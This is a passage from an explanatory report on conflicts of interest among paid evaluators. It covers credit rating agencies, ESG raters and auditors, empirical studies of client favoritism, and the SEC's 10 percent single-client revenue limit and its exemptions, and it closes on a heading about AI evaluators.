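| All except financial companies | 0.25 notches |
| Financial companies only | 0.08 notches, not significant |
| Those with another agency's rating just below AA− or BBB− | 0.85 notches |
| The same, where agencies disagreed | 1.02 notches |

The last two rows cover grades that had practical importance under Indian rules. Mutual funds, for example, could not buy debt rated below BBB−, so a company at BB+ had a lot to gain from one more notch. The estimates are probably too high. Baghai and Becker picked these companies partly because an agency without a consulting contract had given them a low rating, which tends to make any other agency look generous. They therefore advise caution.

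Larger payments were associated with better ratings. The table uses the coefficient from the strictest version of the equation, which is −0.362 for each one-unit increase in log(1 + payment in millions of rupees).

| Annual payment for other services | In dollars, roughly | Predicted advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.52 million rupees (median) | $7,600 | 0.15 notches |
| 1.65 million rupees (average) | $24,000 | 0.35 notches |
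| 10 million rupees | $146,000 | 0.87 notches |
| 43 million rupees (largest) | $630,000 | 1.37 notches |

An earlier draft, Baghai and Becker (2015), also looked at clients' total payments, including rating fees. Clients that paid more in total also received better ratings, but the link was stronger for payments for other services alone, possibly because an agency has more freedom to set the price and amount of consulting work than the price of a rating. The published article mentions a small study of American bonds by Butler and Cornaggia, which found no significant link between rating fees and ratings, although its estimates were imprecise.

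### Whether the better ratings were right

A better rating from one agency is not necessarily a favor, since the other agencies may have been too strict. An agency that advises a company on managing risk could learn reassuring information that its competitors lack, or its advice could make the company safer. In both cases, the agency's clients should default no more often than other companies with the same rating, and perhaps less often.

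Baghai and Becker compared companies that had the same rating from the same agency in the same year. Those that also paid the agency for other services were 1.1 percentage points more likely to default within a year. The average default rate in the sample was 3.8 percent.

This test addresses a question that Efing and Hau left open, because it compares ratings with what later happened to the borrowers. But it is weaker evidence than the comparison of ratings. A default is the same event whichever agency rated the company, so the test has to compare different companies, which differ in unmeasured ways, rather than agencies' treatment of the same company.

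The defaults also come from a small part of the data. About two thirds of the observations for paying clients had AAA or AA ratings, and no company with those ratings defaulted within a year, so the test cannot show whether most of the clients' ratings were too high. Among all companies rated BBB− or better, the extra default rate was about half a percentage point and not statistically significant in the strictest version of the test. Below BBB−, it was about 13 points, but this estimate depends on fewer than 50 observations of paying clients, so a few more or fewer defaults would change it considerably.

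### Choosing the friendliest agency

Reverse causation is a problem here as well. Suppose three honest agencies rate the cement company AA−, A+ and A because they read the same accounts differently. The managers think the first agency understands their business best, so they hire it as a consultant. In the data, the company then gets its best rating from the agency it pays for consulting.

The default test does not rule this out. If the true risk is closer to the middle rating, the AA− was an honest mistake in the company's favor. Companies that choose consultants this way will tend to hire whichever agency has overrated them, so they will default more often than that agency's ratings imply, even though no agency was deliberately lenient.

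Like Efing and Hau's regressions, Baghai and Becker's do not control separately for each pairing of a company and an agency, so they cannot rule out that companies hired agencies that already rated them generously. The previous year's payments predicted the rating better (coefficient −0.215, significant) than current payments did (−0.120, not significant), so the money often came before the rating. But ratings change slowly, so an agency that was generous this year may well have been generous before the company hired it.

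Alternatively, companies may have learned from the agency's consultants how its model worked, and used this to get better ratings than they deserved. Baghai and Becker say they cannot distinguish this from deliberate leniency. The result for investors is much the same, but separating consultants from rating analysts would do less to prevent companies from exploiting the model than to prevent deliberate leniency.

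The payments were also puzzlingly small. CRISIL reported each client's share of its revenue to four decimal places, and for some paying clients the figure still rounded to zero. In the simple inequality described earlier, consider an agency that has a 50 percent chance of losing a client worth 0.01 percent of its revenue, and a quarter of its revenue at stake if exposed. It would gain from leniency only if the chance of exposure was below one in 5,000. A favor of a fraction of a notch may be that hard to detect. More likely, the consulting payment was a sign of a wider relationship, including rating fees and possible future work, that was worth much more than the payment.

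The estimates may understate the problem, because they come from a period when agencies had to publish these relationships. An agency that expects outsiders to check for favoritism has more reason to avoid it.

Baghai and Becker also describe a service in which an agency, for a fee, tells a company what its rating would be after a planned merger or share repurchase. In 2001 Robin Monro-Davies, then chief executive of Fitch, said that his firm had considered selling such assessments and had seen the potential conflicts. An agency that had promised a company a AAA rating would find it harder to change its mind later. S&P and Moody's already sold the service, and Fitch began selling it in 2002.

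### Credit-rating clients and ESG scores

In the Indian case, the agency sold both services to the same company, but Li, Lou and Zhang studied raters that earned little directly from the companies they rated in *Do commercial ties influence ESG ratings?* (*Journal of Accounting Research*, December 2024).

ESG ratings score companies on environmental, social and governance matters, such as pollution, working conditions and the independence of the board. Investors pay for most of them, so an ESG rater normally has less reason than a credit rating agency to please the companies it scores. In April 2019 Moody's announced that it was buying a majority stake in the ESG rater Vigeo Eiris, and later that year S&P's parent bought the ESG ratings business of RobecoSAM. The deals gave both ESG raters a reason to please companies that already paid their new owners for credit ratings.

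The purchases changed the commercial relationship for reasons unrelated to how generous the earlier ratings were, which allows something close to the test missing from the research on securitization. Li and colleagues used more than 25,000 ratings to compare the scores of credit-rating clients and other companies before and after the purchases. They measured each score against the consensus of three other ESG raters, Refinitiv, MSCI and Sustainalytics, so that real improvements, such as cleaner factories, would not be mistaken for leniency. For example, if clients' scores rose by 0.20 relative to the consensus and other companies' scores rose by 0.07, the estimated effect would be 0.13.

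The estimated increase was 0.134, according to Mirova's summary of the article. That is about 17 percent of a standard deviation, enough to move a company from the middle of a normal distribution to roughly the 57th percentile. Clients and other companies had followed similar paths before the purchases. Afterwards, the increase was 0.214 for the third of clients with the closest credit-rating relationships and 0.108 for the third with the weakest.

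The increase was smaller for companies that published clear ESG information or had more long-term institutional shareholders. Li and colleagues suggest that inflated scores would have been easier to detect there. Clients with higher scores sold more green bonds, which finance environmental projects, and were more likely to have the same credit rating agency rate their new bonds, so both sides seem to have benefited.

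After the ESG raters changed owners, their scores for clients became worse at predicting later ESG news. This is evidence against the more innocent explanation that the raters learned useful things from their new owners' credit analysts, which should have made the scores more accurate. Mirova adds that clients with higher scores later had higher greenhouse gas emissions.

The main weakness is that nobody outside the companies knows how the scores rose. Li and colleagues have no direct evidence of pressure from the parent companies and cannot exclude every other explanation. For example, the new owners might have revised the scoring methods in a way that happened to suit the kind of company that has a credit rating. The consensus of three other raters does not establish the correct scores either, since those raters may have their own biases. When an early version of the study came out, Moody's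 and S&P denied intentionally inflating clients' scores, The Business Times reported in *Credit ratings clients of Moody's, S&P had better ESG scores*.

In China, the accounting firm Deloitte began to publish ESG ratings, including ratings of companies whose accounts it audited. But *Navigating New Waters* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) found no evidence that Deloitte inflated its audit clients' ratings. Those ratings predicted bad ESG news better than Deloitte's ratings of other companies did, so what Deloitte learned from auditing seems to have improved them.

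### What a client is worth

The effect of a limit on how much an agency may earn from one client depends on which payments count. Suppose a client provides 3 percent of an agency's revenue through rating fees and another 9 percent through consulting and data. A 10 percent limit that counted only rating fees would allow this, even though the agency would lose 12 percent of its revenue if the client left.

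Counting every payment to the rater may not be enough. After Moody's bought the ESG rater Vigeo Eiris, a company could have paid Vigeo Eiris nothing and still been a valuable client of Moody's. The count should therefore include revenue across the whole corporate group, as in the Indian disclosure rule, which covers an agency's subsidiaries and an issuer's associates. The same applies to an AI evaluator whose parent company sells other services to the developer under review.

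Even a limit that counted all of this would not have affected most of the Indian clients, whose payments were far too small to reach it. Publishing the payments at least lets outsiders compare them with the ratings, which is how Baghai and Becker found the pattern.

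## Evidence that large clients were not favored

Two studies of other markets found no sign that important clients got easier treatment. Economists at the Federal Reserve concluded that rating agencies cared more about their reputations than about pleasing corporate bond issuers. Accounting researchers found that audit offices were, if anything, stricter with the clients that mattered most to them. A later study of corporate bonds, however, found that Moody's became more lenient after 2000, especially with large issuers.

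### Downgrades that the bond market saw coming

An agency can favor a client by delaying a downgrade. Bond prices can reveal the delay, because investors who see that a company is in trouble will sell its bonds without waiting for the agency. Covitz and Harrison (2004) used this idea in *Testing Conflicts of Interest at Bond Rating Agencies with Market Anticipation* to test whether agencies protected issuers.

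Suppose two bonds each lose $10 of their price around a downgrade. The numbers are invented.

| | Fall before the downgrade | Fall after it | Share that investors anticipated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large issuer | $8 | $2 | 80% |
| Small issuer | $5 | $5 | 50% |

If agencies gave large issuers extra time before downgrading them, the market should anticipate more of the bad news about those issuers, as it does here. An agency that wanted to keep investors' trust would instead try to downgrade on time, especially when investors cared most about the downgrade.

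Covitz and Harrison tested these predictions against about 2,000 rating changes by Moody's and S&P and the issuers' bond prices. The pattern of bond price movements before the rating changes strongly favored the reputation explanation, and conflicts of interest did not seem to influence the changes much.

Investors follow large companies more closely than small ones, so they would probably anticipate large companies' downgrades earlier even if the agencies were impartial. This bias would make agencies look more lenient toward large issuers than they were, which makes the finding that large issuers were not favored more convincing.

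However, the test concerns the timing of rating changes, while the studies of securitization examined whether the original rating was too generous. It would also miss a delay that investors failed to notice. The paper came out in January 2004, so its data end before the boom years in which those studies found the largest favors.

Later research has been less favorable to the agencies. Herpfer and Maturana found delayed downgrades for companies with loans whose interest rates depend on the rating. Those loans give a company an unusually strong reason to resist a downgrade, so the finding may not apply to ordinary bonds. Academic opinion has also shifted. *An empirical analysis of changes in the relative timeliness of issuer-paid vs. investor-paid ratings* describes conflicts of interest as the prevailing explanation for late rating changes by issuer-paid agencies.

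### Auditors and their most important local clients

Auditors, like rating agencies, are paid by the companies they assess. In *Does Size Matter?*, Reynolds and Francis (2000) examined whether the Big Five accounting firms were more lenient with clients that brought in more of their income. The figures below come from the September 2000 working paper.

No client was very important to a Big Five firm as a whole. Even the largest accounted for less than 0.2 percent of the combined sales of the American companies the firm audited. But a local office negotiates the contract, runs the audit and issues the report, and at that level the average client's share was around 8 percent. Losing a large client could mean job cuts in the office and lower pay for its partners.

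Reynolds and Francis used the letterhead on each audit report to match 6,747 companies with 499 offices, using accounts for 1996. They did not have the fees, so they estimated each client's importance from its sales:

client importance = log of the client's sales ÷ sum of the logs of sales of all the office's public clients

The measure of client importance uses the logarithm of sales because audit fees follow it closely, but logarithms also shrink the differences between clients. Suppose an office has one client that sells $10 billion a year and nine that sell $10 million each. With sales in thousands of dollars, the largest client's importance is 16 percent and each of the others' is 9 percent, although the largest makes 99 percent of the sales. The measure therefore depends heavily on how many clients an office has, and probably understates how much the office relies on its largest client.

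Reynolds and Francis studied whether auditors issued going-concern reports and how much freedom they allowed managers over accruals. A going-concern report is a warning that an auditor must include when it has substantial doubt that a company will survive the next year, and it often leads the company to change auditors. Accruals are the accounting entries that make profit differ from cash flow, such as an estimate of how many customers will not pay. Managers can use them to make profits look higher or steadier. Reynolds and Francis treated the part of accruals not explained by a company's industry, growth and equipment as discretionary.

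| Outcome | Companies | Estimated change when a client is 10 points more important |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a going-concern report | 2,439 with losses or negative cash flow | From 9.2% to about 10.2% |
| Size of discretionary accruals | 4,952 | From 8.7% to 8.3% of assets |

Both results suggest stricter treatment of important clients. The going-concern result is borderline (p = 0.06), but the accruals result is highly significant and holds both for entries that raise profits and those that lower them. The link with going-concern reports disappeared when Reynolds and Francis measured importance relative to the whole firm, so research that used only firm-wide figures would have missed it.

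Their explanation is that a large client is also a greater risk to the auditor, because a failed audit of a prominent company attracts more attention and larger lawsuits. They point out that a claim for a 10 percent fall in the market value of General Motors would have exceeded the annual worldwide revenue of any Big Five firm. An office that was lenient with a large client would keep most of the fees, while the whole firm would share the losses. But the firms tried to control this by setting common rules on which clients to accept and sharing profits between offices.

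### How far the audit evidence goes

The study does not measure legal risk or reputation separately, so it cannot show that they caused the strictness. Smaller accruals might simply mean that important clients had steadier businesses. The going-concern test also involves companies in trouble, and an audit office has less reason to please a client that may soon be unable to pay it. That objection does not apply to the accruals result, which was similar for healthier and weaker companies.

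Reynolds and Francis, like Efing and Hau, could not have detected leniency that extended to every client. An average can also hide serious exceptions. Enron was one of the largest clients of Arthur Andersen's Houston office, which approved Enron's accounts for years before the company collapsed in 2001, and the scandal destroyed Andersen.

Francis sent the paper to the SEC in September 2000, when it was considering banning auditors from consulting for companies they audited. He wrote that there might be other reasons for the rule, but that there was no evidence that dependence on large clients made auditors lenient. He held a professorship named after KPMG, one of the Big Five accounting firms.

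Francis, Mehta and Zhao (2015) cite a 2009 study by Li that also found stricter reporting when a client was large for its office. *The effect of big four office size on audit quality* found that auditors in larger offices issued more going-concern reports and that their clients showed less sign of managing their earnings. This difference remained after adjusting for each client's relative size, so it is probably explained by something about large offices other than their lower dependence on a typical client. If small offices are generally laxer, that would also have made important clients look favored in the work of Reynolds and Francis, who found the opposite.

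### Moody's after it went public

Moody's was part of the business information company Dun & Bradstreet until October 2000, when it became a separate, publicly traded company. Former employees later told the official inquiry into the financial crisis that after the split, revenue and market share became more important than careful ratings. The chief executive, Raymond McDaniel, said he had not noticed any particular change in culture.

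Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou (2014), in *Did Going Public Impair Moody's Credit Ratings?*, tested the employees' account by comparing Moody's with S&P, which remained a division of the publisher McGraw-Hill. Both agencies rated nearly all American corporate bonds, so the comparison uses two ratings of the same bond:

rating difference = S&P's rating − Moody's rating

Moody's went from being stricter than S&P on new bonds in 1995–1999 to being more lenient in 2001–2005, a shift of almost 0.6 notches. The average difference between their ratings (S&P's minus Moody's, where lower numbers are better ratings) rose from −0.302 for 5,722 bonds in the first period to +0.286 for 2,783 bonds in the second. In the 2013 version of their paper, Kedia and colleagues estimated the benefit to an issuer at about 13 basis points of yield, or roughly $180,000 a year on an average bond issue of $141 million. They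 found no evidence that S&P had changed its standards, so the shift came mainly from Moody's.

The first draft, from October 2012, gives separate estimates for large issuers. Kedia and colleagues counted a new bond in this group if it was larger than the median and its issuer had sold more than the median amount of debt over the previous three years. The table shows how Moody's treated these bonds compared with others, in both cases relative to S&P.

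| | Before Moody's went public | After |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of new bonds | 0.21 notches stricter | 0.10 notches more lenient |
| Share of the year in which Moody's had the better rating, minus the share in which S&P did, for existing bonds | 13 points lower | 8 points lower |

Moody's therefore loosened its ratings for large issuers more than for others. Large issuers' disadvantage became a small advantage on new bonds. On existing bonds it narrowed, but they still did slightly worse than others relative to S&P. The cutoff for "large" is also low, so the group includes many companies that were far less important to an agency than Countrywide.

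The 2013 version adds evidence more closely linked to mortgage securities by showing that Moody's also became especially generous to the corporate bonds of companies that issued a lot of structured finance. That would make sense if Moody's was using bond ratings to win more valuable business elsewhere, as the research on banks' own ratings also suggests.

Kedia and colleagues found little evidence that Moody's higher ratings became better at predicting defaults, as they should have if Moody's had been too strict before 2000 and then corrected itself. Growing competition from Fitch does not seem to explain the whole change, because Moody's also became more lenient in industries where Fitch's presence had grown least. The change appeared even when only 1999 and 2001 were compared.

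Still, this is one event at one company, and Kedia and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed something else that affected Moody's more than S&P. *Large shareholders and credit ratings* (2017), by the same researchers, identifies Moody's own shareholders as another possible influence. From 2001 to 2010, Berkshire Hathaway and Davis Selected Advisors together owned about 23.5 percent of Moody's, and Moody's gave more favorable ratings than S&P or Fitch to important companies in which those two shareholders had invested.

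These results conflict less with Covitz and Harrison than they first appear to. Before 2000, Moody's was relatively strict with large issuers, as one would expect from an agency that put its reputation first. Covitz and Harrison may have been right about the agencies they studied, but their conclusion does not seem to hold for Moody's from 2000 onward.

### When a bigger client also means a bigger loss

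The inequality for leniency, s × q > p × L, treated the loss from exposure, L, as the same for every client. The explanation that Reynolds and Francis give implies that L is larger for larger clients. Suppose exposure costs m times the revenue the client brings, so that L = m × s. The client's share of revenue, s, then cancels out, and leniency pays when

q > p × m

The client's size now matters only if it changes one of these three numbers. The table uses the earlier 50 percent chance of losing the client (q) and 2 percent chance of exposure (p), with invented values for m.

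| Loss as a multiple of the client's revenue | p × m, small client | p × m, large client | Leniency pays for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 for both | 20% | 20% | Both |
| 10 for small, 40 for large | 20% | 80% | Small client only |
| 40 for small, 10 for large | 80% | 20% | Large client only |

Auditors may be in the second row, because damages in a lawsuit depend on how much a client's shareholders lose, and those losses can grow faster than the audit fee. Rating agencies may be in the third row if a bad mortgage deal reduces investors' trust by about the same amount whoever issued it. This would reconcile the two sets of findings, but it is conjecture, because none of the studies measured what an agency or auditor would lose.

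Revenue share alone does not reconcile the findings. A low share might explain why Covitz and Harrison found no important favors among thousands of bond issuers, but they did not test this. Reynolds and Francis estimated each client's share of an office's revenue and found that clients with a higher share were treated more strictly.

### Slow errors, lawsuits and booms

Errors also come to light at different speeds. A going-concern decision covers the next year, so a mistake can become obvious within months, while a mortgage rating may take years to fail. This could explain why auditors were more careful, but no study covered here compares quick and slow errors in the same market. The closest evidence comes from Li, Lou and Zhang, who found that ESG scores rose less for clients that published clear information. Their finding concerns how easily outsiders could detect favoritism, not how soon.

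The threat of lawsuits may make evaluators stricter without making them more accurate. Basu and colleagues, cited by Reynolds and Francis, found that auditors were more conservative in periods of greater legal liability. Rating agencies had long argued in American courts that their ratings were opinions protected as free speech. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 included many reforms, one of which made it easier to sue them. Dimitrov, Palia and Tang found that agencies then gave corporate bonds lower ratings and issued more false warnings, and that their downgrades became less informative. The study does not separate the effect of easier lawsuits from that of the other reforms, or show whether large clients lost any advantage.

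The effect of a boom has the most direct support. He and colleagues found a yield penalty on large issuers' AAA securities in the quieter years only when they used issuer fixed effects, and Efing and Hau found larger favors in 2004–2006 than in ordinary years. But favors do not seem to require a boom, since Moody's was already loosening its corporate ratings in 2001, during a recession. Reynolds and Francis used accounts from a single year, so they could not test whether auditors also become more lenient during booms.

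## The American 10 percent limit on revenue from one client

American law allows issuers to pay for ratings, but it forbids a registered agency to rate a client that provides 10 percent or more of its revenue. Even the biggest mortgage issuer probably provided well under 10 percent of revenue at each of the largest agencies. The limit has mainly been a problem for small and new agencies.

### What the rule prohibits

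The Credit Rating Agency Reform Act of September 2006 gave the SEC power to register and supervise rating agencies. A registered agency is a "nationally recognized statistical rating organization", whose ratings count under federal rules. The SEC (2007) proposed rules on conflicts of interest in February 2007 and approved the final version in May, which took effect on June 26.

Rule 17g-5 allows most conflicts of interest if the agency discloses them and has procedures to manage them. An agency may take money from issuers, for example, because the SEC thought a ban could make it hard for agencies to operate. The SEC banned only four conflicts outright, which it considered avoidable and difficult to manage. These included an analyst's direct ownership of securities in a company that he or she rates and an agency's dependence on one client.

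Paragraph (c)(1) prohibits an agency from issuing or maintaining a rating solicited by a person who provided 10 percent or more of the agency's net revenue in the most recently ended fiscal year. The threshold was unchanged in the Code of Federal Regulations (2021), and the SEC announced a case under the rule in 2022.

Net revenue includes everything the client pays the agency for any service, minus rebates. Consulting fees therefore count if the agency itself does the consulting. But the SEC left out the revenue of affiliated companies that are not in the rating business, so the percentage can understate a client's value to the corporate group.

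The limit takes effect only after the year in which a client reaches it. If a client provides 9 percent of an agency's revenue in 2024 and 15 percent in 2025, the agency may rate all of the client's deals throughout 2025. From January 2026 it may not rate new ones and must withdraw its existing ratings for that client, so investors who hold the older securities lose the agency's monitoring. The rule gives an agency near the limit a strong reason to turn away some of the client's work, but it does not add a reason to be strict about the work the agency accepts.

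### Where the figure of 10 percent came from

The SEC reasoned that a client of this size could exercise "substantial influence". The rating agency would find it hard to remain impartial because it would lose so much income if the client left.

The SEC based the 10 percent figure on its understanding that a single client usually provided a very small part of an agency's revenue. In a 2003 report, it had put the typical share from one issuer at less than 1 percent. The SEC therefore chose a limit that existing agencies could easily meet, and called 10 percent "a very high threshold". It did not estimate how large a client has to be before ratings suffer.

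Seven commenters on the proposal, including S&P and Fitch, wanted the SEC to let agencies manage this conflict instead of prohibiting it. LACE Financial, a smaller American agency, did not ask for a change, but warned that an agency rating structured products for a large client might need a waiver. R&I, a smaller Japanese agency, made a similar point. The SEC kept the ban, but said it would monitor the ban's effect on structured finance and consider exemptions. LACE received the first exemption eight months after the rule took effect.

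The simple inequality for leniency, s × q > p × L, gives some idea of how permissive the limit is. In the earlier table of revenue shares above which leniency is profitable, the threshold reached 10 percent only in the most reassuring case and was 5 percent or less in all the others. The numbers were invented, but under this inequality a 10 percent limit deters leniency only if exposure is fairly likely and very costly.

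### A client list that the public cannot see

To check compliance, the SEC needs to know what each of an agency's clients pays. Rule 17g-3 requires each registered agency to file a list of its 20 largest issuers and subscribers, with the net revenue from each, within 90 days after its fiscal year ends. The agency must add any underwriter or rated borrower that brought in at least as much as the twentieth client on the list. An underwriter that arranges deals for many small issuers can therefore appear on the list even if none of those issuers does.

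The list does not need an audit. The SEC proposed requiring one but dropped the idea after agencies said it would be difficult and too expensive. An authorized person at the agency has to sign a statement that the figures are fair. The rule, headed *Annual financial and other reports to be filed or furnished*, was still in force in June 2026.

Agencies can ask the SEC to keep the list of their largest clients confidential, and the SEC designed the system assuming that only it would see the list. Investors therefore cannot tell whether an issuer provides 0.1 percent or 9 percent of an agency's revenue.

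Researchers cannot see the lists of client revenue that the SEC has collected since 2007, so they have to estimate what each client is worth to an agency. The SEC could match those figures with ratings and later losses to test directly whether agencies favor the clients that pay them most. That study would not cover the mortgage boom, the period of greatest interest, because the first lists came after it.

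### Why a 10 percent issuer stays under the limit

At Moody's in 2006, structured finance provided 44 percent of revenue. Suppose one issuer accounted for 10 percent of that business:

10% × 44% = 4.4% of the agency's revenue

An issuer that provided 10 percent of Moody's structured finance revenue would have paid it about $89 million. To reach the limit, the issuer would have needed to provide almost 23 percent of that revenue, and no issuer is known to have been that large. Yet He and colleagues estimated that in 2006 investors demanded about 12 percent more spread on AAA securities from issuers with a 10 percent market share.

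The calculation assumes that fees are proportional to the value of the securities, that the issuer gives this agency the same share of its business as other issuers do, and that all structured finance is a single market. None of these assumptions is quite true. Countrywide and General Motors had about 10 percent of the market for home mortgage securities, which is only part of structured finance. S&P was willing to negotiate fees with issuers that brought it a lot of business, while complicated deals could cost more to rate. In the table, one assumption changes at a time and the agency's total revenue stays the same.

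| Assumption | Client's share of the agency's revenue |
|---|---|
| Basic calculation | 4.4% |
| Home mortgages bring in only half of structured finance revenue | 2.2% |
| The issuer gets a 25 percent discount | 3.3% |
| The issuer's deals cost 50 percent more to rate | 6.6% |
| The agency rates nothing except structured finance | 10% |

A large, diversified agency stays under the limit in every row, and only the specialist in the last row reaches it, with the same client.

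This does not prove that agencies favored clients below the limit. The study by He and colleagues measured market share, not revenue share, and higher yields have several other possible explanations. But if its result does reflect favors, the American limit would not have prevented them, because it would have allowed Moody's to rate such an issuer without restriction.

The rule also applies to each client separately, so it does not limit the combined revenue from several large clients. The ten largest issuers sold 59 percent of new mortgage securities in 2006. If their share of all structured finance had been the same, they would together have provided about 26 percent of Moody's revenue, but none would have been near 10 percent on its own.

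### Exemptions for small agencies

The limit is much harder to meet for an agency with few clients. An agency whose clients all pay the same amount needs at least 11 of them, because with ten, each would provide exactly 10 percent of its revenue and so reach the limit.

Realpoint was a small Pennsylvania agency that specialized in commercial mortgage securities, according to its chief executive's testimony to the SEC, *Statement of Robert G. Dobilas* (2009). It would have broken the rule as soon as it registered, because one client had provided at least 10 percent of its revenue in 2007. The SEC's *Order Granting Temporary Exemption of Realpoint LLC From the Conflict of Interest* (2008) exempted it until January 1, 2009. The SEC did this partly because another registered agency would increase competition, according to CFO's *Realpoint Okayed by SEC as a Rating Firm* (2008).

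Realpoint later became Morningstar Credit Ratings, and LACE became Kroll Bond Rating Agency. The SEC's *NRSRO Orders and Notices* lists four exemptions for each business.

| Date of exemption | Agency | Details |
|---|---|---|
| February 2008 | LACE | Granted when it first registered |
| June 2008 | Realpoint | Until January 2009 |
| September 2011 | Kroll | Until January 2013, while it began rating structured finance |
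| March 2012 | Morningstar | Temporary |
| December 2013 | Kroll and Morningstar | No client above 20 percent of revenue in 2013 or 2014 |
| October 2015 | Kroll | Until January 2017, with no client above 19.5 percent in 2015 or 2016 |
| December 2015 | Morningstar | Temporary, limited and conditional |

In *Statement on the Commission's Issuance of Certain Exemptive Orders*, SEC commissioner Aguilar (2014) objected to the repeated extensions and complained that the December 2013 orders gave no timetable for complying with the rule. He obtained letters from both agencies about their plans and said he expected the 20 percent cap to fall if they needed another exemption. Kroll's next exemption lowered the cap by half a percentage point.

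Kroll had told the SEC that its revenue was becoming more diversified, but that there were only a limited number of commercial mortgage issuers, and that market conditions and barriers to entry had held back its growth elsewhere. The SEC's *Order Granting Temporary, Limited, and Conditional Exemption of Kroll Bond Rating Agency* (2015) accepted this, but set several conditions besides the cap:

- At least once a quarter, Kroll's compliance officer had to review a sample of rating files for any client above 10 percent, check that commercial concerns had not influenced the ratings, and report to the chief executive and the board.
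- Within five business days of the end of each quarter, the chief executive had to certify to the SEC that ratings for those clients had sufficiently followed Kroll's procedures, and identify the ratings.
- Kroll had to disclose publicly that it had such a client or clients. The order did not require it to publish their names.
- Kroll had to deal with any problems that SEC examiners found, and keep records showing that it had met the conditions.

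These checks examine the ratings more closely than the ordinary rule does. A diversified agency with a client that provides 9 percent of its revenue does not have to sample that client's files every quarter or have its chief executive certify the ratings. However, most of the checks relied on Kroll's own staff, who had an interest in keeping the client. Internal reviewers can find an email about fees or an unexplained change to a model, but they are less likely to notice that analysts made every close judgment in the client's favor.

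Kroll is still registered, and the SEC's list, last reviewed in January 2026, shows no further exemption for it. Kroll has probably brought its largest clients below 10 percent of revenue, but outsiders cannot confirm this because the client lists are confidential. Morningstar Credit Ratings gave up its registration in December 2019, after its parent company bought DBRS, a larger agency.

Trying to diversify can also create problems. In May 2020 the SEC penalized Morningstar Credit Ratings because analysts who rated asset-backed securities had also helped to find and win clients in 2015 and 2016, when the agency was supposed to be reducing its dependence on its largest clients.

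The SEC granted exemptions on the grounds that competition improves ratings. A strict limit would protect Moody's, S&P and Fitch from new competitors, which usually start with one or two large clients. But more competition does not always produce better ratings, so the exemptions allowed a definite conflict of interest for a benefit that may not follow. In Lo's model, competition makes ratings worse, and when S&P returned to the commercial mortgage market after being shut out, it rated deals more generously than its competitors did.

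The SEC has not excused every breach. In June 2022 Egan-Jones, another small agency, and its chief executive, Sean Egan, settled charges that included a violation of the 10 percent limit. FindKnowDo's *Credit Rating Agency Settles SEC Charges for Conflict of Interest Violations* reports that the SEC found that a client had contributed more than 10 percent of the agency's revenue in the previous year and that business considerations had unduly influenced the agency. This is only one case at a small agency, but it is an example of the danger the rule was meant to prevent.

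### European and audit thresholds

The European Union set a lower threshold but requires only disclosure when a client exceeds it. Under its 2009 regulation on rating agencies, an agency must publish the name of any rated entity or related third party, such as the bank that arranges a deal, that provides more than 5 percent of the agency's annual revenue. The agency may continue to rate the client, but investors can take the relationship into account.

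For auditors, the international code of ethics sets a threshold of 15 percent of the firm's total fees for fees from any one client that is a listed company, bank or other organization of public interest. If the fees exceed the threshold for two years in a row, the firm must consider whether an outside accountant should review the audit before the firm publishes its opinion on the second year. After five years, the firm must resign unless there is a compelling public interest in its staying. The code gives a small firm time to find other clients without a special exemption.

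| | American rating rule | European rating rule | International audit code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10% or more | More than 5% | More than 15%, two years in a row |
| Consequence | The agency may not rate the client | The agency publishes the client's name | Possible outside review, then resignation after five years |
| Client at 4.4% of revenue | Not affected | Not affected | Not affected |
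| Fewest equal-sized clients that avoid the threshold | 11 | 20 | 7 |

None of the three rules would have applied to the mortgage issuer in the 4.4 percent example. The European rule comes closest, and would have applied if the issuer's deals had cost slightly more than average to rate.

The audit threshold also has the weakness that Reynolds and Francis identified, because it is based on dependence across the whole firm rather than in the local office that does the audit. Under the code, firms should also consider dependence at the level of an office or partner, but there is no set percentage for it. A rating agency could have a similar problem if one issuer brought in much of its mortgage department's revenue, because that department's managers might care more about their own results than the agency's.

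### Taking the choice of agency away from issuers

The revenue limit reduces s, the client's share of the agency's revenue in the inequality. The alternative is to reduce q, the chance that the client will leave if the agency refuses a favor. If issuers could not choose who rated their deals, even a client that provided a large share of an agency's revenue would have less power over it.

In 2010, Senators Al Franken, a Minnesota Democrat, and Roger Wicker, a Republican, proposed an amendment to the financial reform bill covering structured finance. It would have created a board, with investors in the majority, to assign an agency to each new deal for its initial rating. The board could have chosen agencies at random or by past performance, but could not have followed the issuer's preference. The issuer would still have paid for the initial rating and could have bought further ratings from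 agencies of its choice.

The Senate passed the amendment by 64 votes to 35 in May 2010. House and Senate negotiators then removed the requirement to create the board. The final law, the Dodd-Frank Act, instead required the SEC to study the idea and to set up an assignment system if it considered one necessary or appropriate. In a December 2012 report, the SEC's staff recommended a public discussion. The SEC held the discussion in May 2013 but did not create the system.

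The case for assigning agencies to issuers is strongest where a few issuers control most of the work, because an agency could no longer win their business through a reputation for leniency. Assignment would also help small agencies, which could get work without first winning over a large client. Investors could compare the assigned rating with any that the issuer had bought. If the assigned agency allowed an AAA share of 80 percent and the issuer's chosen agency allowed 85 percent, investors would have reason to question the difference.

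Opponents argued that an agency with guaranteed work would have less reason to invest in better analysis. Assigning deals by performance could restore some of that incentive, but the board would need to know which agencies had been accurate. Errors in mortgage ratings can take years to appear, so the board might reward an agency during a boom for ratings that prove wrong after a crash. Investors might also treat an assigned rating as government-approved and do less checking of their own.

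The amendment would not have reduced q to zero either. Issuers would still have chosen which agencies provided any additional ratings, and banks would still have chosen which agencies rated their own debt and sold them other services. An assigned agency could have been lenient to protect that business, as the research on banks' ratings suggests. Assignment would work better if it covered every rating that investors or regulators required, but the government would then control much more of the industry.

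The SEC did adopt a more modest measure to reduce the power issuers gain from choosing their rating agency. Under another part of Rule 17g-5, an agency hired by an issuer to rate a structured deal must list the deal on a password-protected website and obtain a written promise that the issuer or arranger will post all the information it gives the agency. Other registered agencies can then use the same information to publish their own ratings. An agency that looks at ten or more deals in a year must rate at least 10 percent of them to keep its access, a condition meant to prevent agencies from collecting data without issuing ratings.

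In principle, an agency that lost a deal for being too strict could use the information the rule provides to publish its own rating anyway, exposing another agency's favor to the issuer. But it has little financial reason to do so, because the issuer would not pay for the rating and the agency might offend a client whose next deal it hopes to win.

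## AI evaluators and the few developers they depend on

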